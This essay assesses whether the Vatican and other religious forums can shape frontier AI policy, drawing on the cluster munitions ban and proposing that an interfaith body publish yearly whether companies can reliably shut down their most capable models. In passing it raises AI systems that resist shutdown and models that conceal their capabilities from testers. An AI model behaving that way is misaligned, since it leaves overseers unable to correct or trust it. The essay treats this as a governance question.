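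Hoffman remembers suggesting at one meeting that AI might eventually make a better judge than a human. A Catholic participant asked, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" Hoffman had been thinking about the accuracy of the sentences, and the question made him consider who should pass them. A conversation like this can change how an executive thinks about a product, but it is less clear that it can affect how fast a company trains its next model.

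Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley pastor with graduate training in computer science, told Crux (2026) about a two-day session he attended with a Vatican official. The first day was with Anthropic, and the second was with other companies, including OpenAI and Google. The companies therefore all spoke with the Church, but they may not have spoken with one another.

The assembly at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026 brought staff from competing laboratories into one meeting. The physicist Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate, said the Vatican had gathered a range of people that arguably nobody else could have, according to Religion Watch. He may be right, but the Vatican, which contributed the place and the prestige, relied on its partners for much of the expertise. One organising partner was Pugwash, a network of scientists that has arranged private talks between experts from hostile countries since 1957.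 *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (Pugwash, 2026) describes the network's part in the assembly.

For talks to lead to action, participants also need the authority to commit their companies, which researchers usually lack. American companies that privately agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and the Church cannot exempt them. The Vatican now has another format that might suit chief executives better. Posner's *At The Vatican, Global Leaders Grapple With AI’s Moral Stakes* describes the first Borgo Dialogues, where leaders spent three days offline discussing real decisions they faced instead of their public commitments. Chief executives could usefully discuss whether to train a more powerful model in that format, provided a competitor was present.

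### Public pressure

Schmidt also said that he might reach a million people, whereas the pope could reach two billion. His estimate for the pope was generous, since the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and it doesn't measure how many people the pope would persuade.

In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. These figures are for Americans in general, and "guardrails" could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to a ban on superintelligence, so the poll doesn't show what parishioners think about loss of control. It does suggest that churches would achieve little by arguing that AI needs rules. They could do more by making the subject a priority for people who already agree, through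 sermons, study groups and visits to legislators.

Scientists have asked religious communities for this kind of help. In its declaration on nuclear war, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) called on "communities of faith", among others, to help put pressure on world leaders. A defender of the declaration told Truthout she had never expected it to change the world by itself, and compared it to a demonstration, which has to be part of a longer effort.

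Religious teaching on AI doesn't automatically produce political pressure, though. Elizabeth Vish and Fatima Faisal Khan work at the think tank that helped write the courses for churches and mosques. At a June 2026 meeting in Washington about the pope's encyclical, they were struck by how well its call for "digital sobriety" fitted both Christian and Muslim ideas of self-restraint. But in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (2026), they also point out that this call treats AI as a matter of personal choice, when AI requires national and global policy. For example, a congregation could give up chatbots for Lent or Ramadan without affecting what any laboratory trains.

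### Norms, Beijing and verification

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has a status at the United Nations that no other religious authority shares. It has been a permanent observer since 1964, which lets it speak in the General Assembly but not vote. It is also a full party to some treaties, including the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, so it joins those talks as a member. Groups such as the World Council of Churches attend UN meetings as non-governmental organisations.

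A religious forum could use this access to promote norms that governments are already close to accepting. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist who attended the July assembly, recommends starting with such norms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, she said that the American and Chinese presidents were able to agree to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands partly because both countries already had that policy. The equivalent for frontier AI might be a rule against deploying any system its operators can't shut down, since no government wants such a system. Someone outside the forum would probably have to write the rule. Brian Green, who belongs to a Vatican research group on AI, said at the same webinar that the Church prefers to set out the ethics and leave experts to apply them.

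The Vatican looks less promising as a channel between Washington and Beijing, although Hart suggests in *The race to AGI-pill the pope* that its neutrality could be decisive in mediating between them on AGI. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan but not with Beijing, and the pope is American. By contrast, when the Vatican helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014, its embassy in Havana had stayed open through decades of communist rule. Mares noted a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences at the July assembly, but neither she nor Clarke mentions anyone from China.

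The two governments also need a go-between less than they did. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Brookings describes how each side in such a dialogue could explain how it assesses and handles a particular risk, give regular updates, and commit to calling when something urgent happens. The participants would need to be officials and engineers. Dumbacher adds that Washington has a nuclear hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing, and only governments can set one up.

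Religious forums can contribute almost nothing directly to verification. They have no inspectors, no access to data centres and no means of testing whether a model conceals what it can do. Even the specialists at the July assembly had trouble understanding each other because, Dumbacher said, the nuclear experts, AI experts and laureates all used different language. Religious leaders can demand that companies and governments let qualified people check, but this adds to public pressure more than to verification.

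### How governments came to ban cluster munitions

Religious groups helped to get cluster munitions banned. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill people who step on them or pick them up. In 2003 Pax Christi Netherlands, a forerunner of PAX, hosted the meeting in The Hague where campaigners founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. Most of its leading members, such as Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, were secular.

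The campaigners first tried the UN convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2006 the Holy See and five other states proposed negotiating a treaty there, but the convention works by consensus and the major military powers wouldn't agree. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention. The Holy See joined the group of seven states that steered the new talks, so a religious authority was helping to run the negotiation as well as campaigning for a result. Silvano Tomasi, its envoy to the UN in Geneva at the time, is now a cardinal. Catholic Review reports that he spoke at the public launch of the laureates' 2025 declaration, and he also addressed the 2026 assembly.

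The most useful technical evidence came from people who clear unexploded bombs. Some governments wanted an exemption for newer bomblets that were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact, leaving fewer than 1% behind. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, worked with a Norwegian defence research institute and a bomb disposal expert to study one such model, the M85, after Israel had used it in Lebanon. They found that around 10% had failed, which badly weakened the case for an exemption. Survivors who had lost limbs to the bomblets also lobbied the delegates in person.

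At a conference in Dublin in May 2008, Britain agreed to give up its cluster munitions, and 107 governments adopted the treaty banning them. Religious leaders had published their joint letter only a month earlier, too late to be decisive. The earlier work of Pax Christi and the Holy See probably mattered more, though nobody can say whether Norway and the secular campaigners would have succeeded without them.

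The treaty has more than 100 members, which have destroyed over a million cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

The campaign against cluster munitions is an encouraging precedent for one against autonomous weapons, but less so for one about superintelligence. Every country that gave up cluster munitions made some civilians safer, even if the largest armies kept theirs. A treaty on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would leave out most of the companies able to build it. Norway and the campaigners against cluster munitions could also work around governments that refused, but a campaign on frontier AI has to win over the United States and China, the two governments with the most to lose.

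That campaign's annual reporting would transfer more easily. Since 2010, its *Cluster Munition Monitor* has recorded, country by country, who has used, made and destroyed the weapons.

### What critics say, and how a forum could answer

Clergy rarely know enough about machine learning to tell a sound safety measure from a bad one, but they can ask people who do. The Vatican has its own scientific academy, whose members don't have to be Catholic. In 1981, Pope John Paul II sent delegations of its scientists to explain the effects of nuclear war to the American and Soviet leaders, among others. John-Clark Levin, the AGI researcher who thought the encyclical should have covered AGI, wants the Vatican to hold a formal scientific consultation on the subject, as Pope Francis did on climate change. This would take time, and Levin fears the Church will wait for certainty until it is too late to act.

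Lack of enforcement is harder to remedy. KQED (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders mostly seem sceptical of the pope's guidance. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, David Barstow of the World Council of Churches' AI working group read out a reaction to the encyclical that he had asked Claude to write in the voice of Martin Luther. In it, Luther complains that "princes and merchants may nod politely and change nothing". Kim Daniels, the moderator, replied that the pope asks a great deal of ordinary citizens in the encyclical, and that it had reached a wider audience than any papal document she could remember. Her reply is fair for governments, because citizens vote, but companies are less exposed to public pressure. Green said that their response to ethical advice often "just comes down to the bottom line". The campaigners against cluster munitions also lacked enforcement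 power, but they persuaded governments that had it.

Another problem is that Catholicism dominates the dialogue with the industry. Hoffman said he would also accept an invitation from "a council of important Buddhists", but he hasn't received one. According to The Atlantic, this is because Catholicism is the most centralised global religion, so a company can deal with a few leaders who may influence how more than a billion people use AI. James Keating, quoted in Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026), exaggerates when he calls the Church "the only game in town" for bringing morality into the AI debate, given the many interfaith meetings of 2026. But the imbalance still matters, because a norm that looks Catholic may have little influence in India, China or the Gulf states. The Vatican could reduce the problem by sharing the invitations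 and the agenda with others, as it did for the signing in Hiroshima.

To host talks between rival AI companies, a religious forum would need OpenAI and Google to believe that it is impartial, but companies and campaigners can both use such a forum for their own purposes. Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker at the launch of the encyclical, and critics said this amounted to giving it an award. A Vatican official replied, "You can't invite everyone", and said the Vatican would accept the criticism. McGuire defended the choice by citing Anthropic's work on safety, and claimed that the company employs about 60 of the world's 100 or so specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He may be right about the company, but he had also contributed to Claude's constitution, and someone at Anthropic emails him about once a week.

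Even a sincere company may not be able to deliver what its representatives promise. The European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026) compares the pope's guest with the Manhattan Project scientists who used their prestige and Washington contacts to argue, unsuccessfully, for controls on nuclear weapons.

Campaigners have tried to influence the Vatican too. Levin gathered about three dozen academics, policy researchers and priests to get AGI onto its agenda, and in November 2025 he gave one of the pope's secretaries a letter about it. The encyclical still left AGI out, as Field points out in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, so the Vatican can evidently resist lobbying. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an adviser to the pope, admits that technology companies could manipulate the dialogue, but thinks the Church should "stay in the game". A forum can limit the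 risk of manipulation by publishing who pays for it and who drafted its texts.

Political division is a bigger obstacle in Washington than in most capitals. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Pope Leo has opposed Trump's war in Iran, so the White House may regard a Vatican proposal as coming from an opponent. Among investors, Marc Andreessen mocked the pope's call for moral discernment with a meme that he later deleted, and Peter Thiel has called sceptics of technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Evangelical leaders who support the president, such as Johnnie Moore, may get a better hearing for the same demand. This is a reason to have several religious forums, each with access to different governments.

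The last worry is that talk of superintelligence could draw attention away from the harms that AI already causes. So far the opposite seems to be happening in Catholic circles. When Levin went to a forum for Catholic AI developers in Rome, its workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, and he had to arrange his discussions of AGI as side events. More people wanted to come to his dinner than the restaurant could seat. Michael Hanby, a Catholic philosopher, told The Atlantic that he worries less about an AI apocalypse than about people becoming less human by leaving reflection and friendship to chatbots. The worry is more serious for a small interfaith organisation, because if its only policy officer spends the year on superintelligence, nobody will be working on child protection.

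### A place to negotiate or a place to form opinion?

Much of the disagreement about religious venues comes from confusing different kinds of meeting. A gathering of bishops will not produce a treaty, and a closed meeting of executives will not change what voters think.

| | Negotiation | Private dialogue | Forming opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | People who can commit a government or company | People who know the subject and will speak candidly | As many people as possible |
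| How public it is | Closed until there is a text | Closed throughout | Open |
| What it can produce | Binding obligations | Trust, and a better understanding of the other side | Pressure on people who can negotiate |
| Religious example | The Holy See in the talks on cluster munitions | The Minerva Dialogues | The campaign against autonomous weapons |

Religious forums are best suited to shaping opinion, and the Vatican has shown that it can host private dialogue. Such forums are poorly suited to negotiating limits on frontier AI because they can't bind the companies or offer concessions in exchange for others. The Holy See could still join a negotiation that governments started, as it did with cluster munitions.

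A single forum will struggle to host frank private discussion and apply public pressure at the same time. Executives speak freely at the Minerva Dialogues because nobody will quote them, but that privacy also means the dialogues put no public pressure on anyone. If the Vatican started publishing what the executives said, they would probably stop coming. An organisation that wants to do both should run them as separate projects with different staff.

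### A modest test

An interfaith body could find out with fairly little effort whether it has any influence on frontier AI. It would adopt one demand that outsiders can check, put it to every company that builds frontier models, and publish each company's answer every year. Religions for Peace would be a reasonable candidate, since its next world assembly, in 2027, could adopt the demand.

The choice of demand matters most. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's demand that developers publish their models' principles is easy to check but too easy to satisfy. A better demand would be for each company to publish an outside evaluator's annual report on whether staff can reliably shut down its most capable model, even if it uses that model only internally.

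The religious body would check whether the account exists, whether it covers internal models, who paid the evaluator, and whether the company could change the wording. It wouldn't need to judge the engineering. Two or three technically trained staff could do the checks, perhaps with help from the universities that already test how AI models treat religion. The body should take no money for this work from AI companies or from groups campaigning for a prohibition, and it should publish its first report even if every company refuses to answer.

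The religious body should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. If, after three reports, no company had changed its practice, no legislator or investor had used the findings, and few congregations had heard of them, the organisers could conclude that they have more influence on other subjects and return to those. If companies did start to publish the accounts, that wouldn't prove the religious body was the cause, because governments and evaluators are asking for similar things. The organisers could get better evidence by asking the companies' staff what had prompted the change, and by checking whether companies criticised in one report had improved by the next.

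The test would show whether a religious body is willing to criticise, by name, a company whose executives attend its meetings. It would not replace the red line that Jewish and Christian leaders adopted in 2025, because a company could meet the demand in full and still build a superintelligence.
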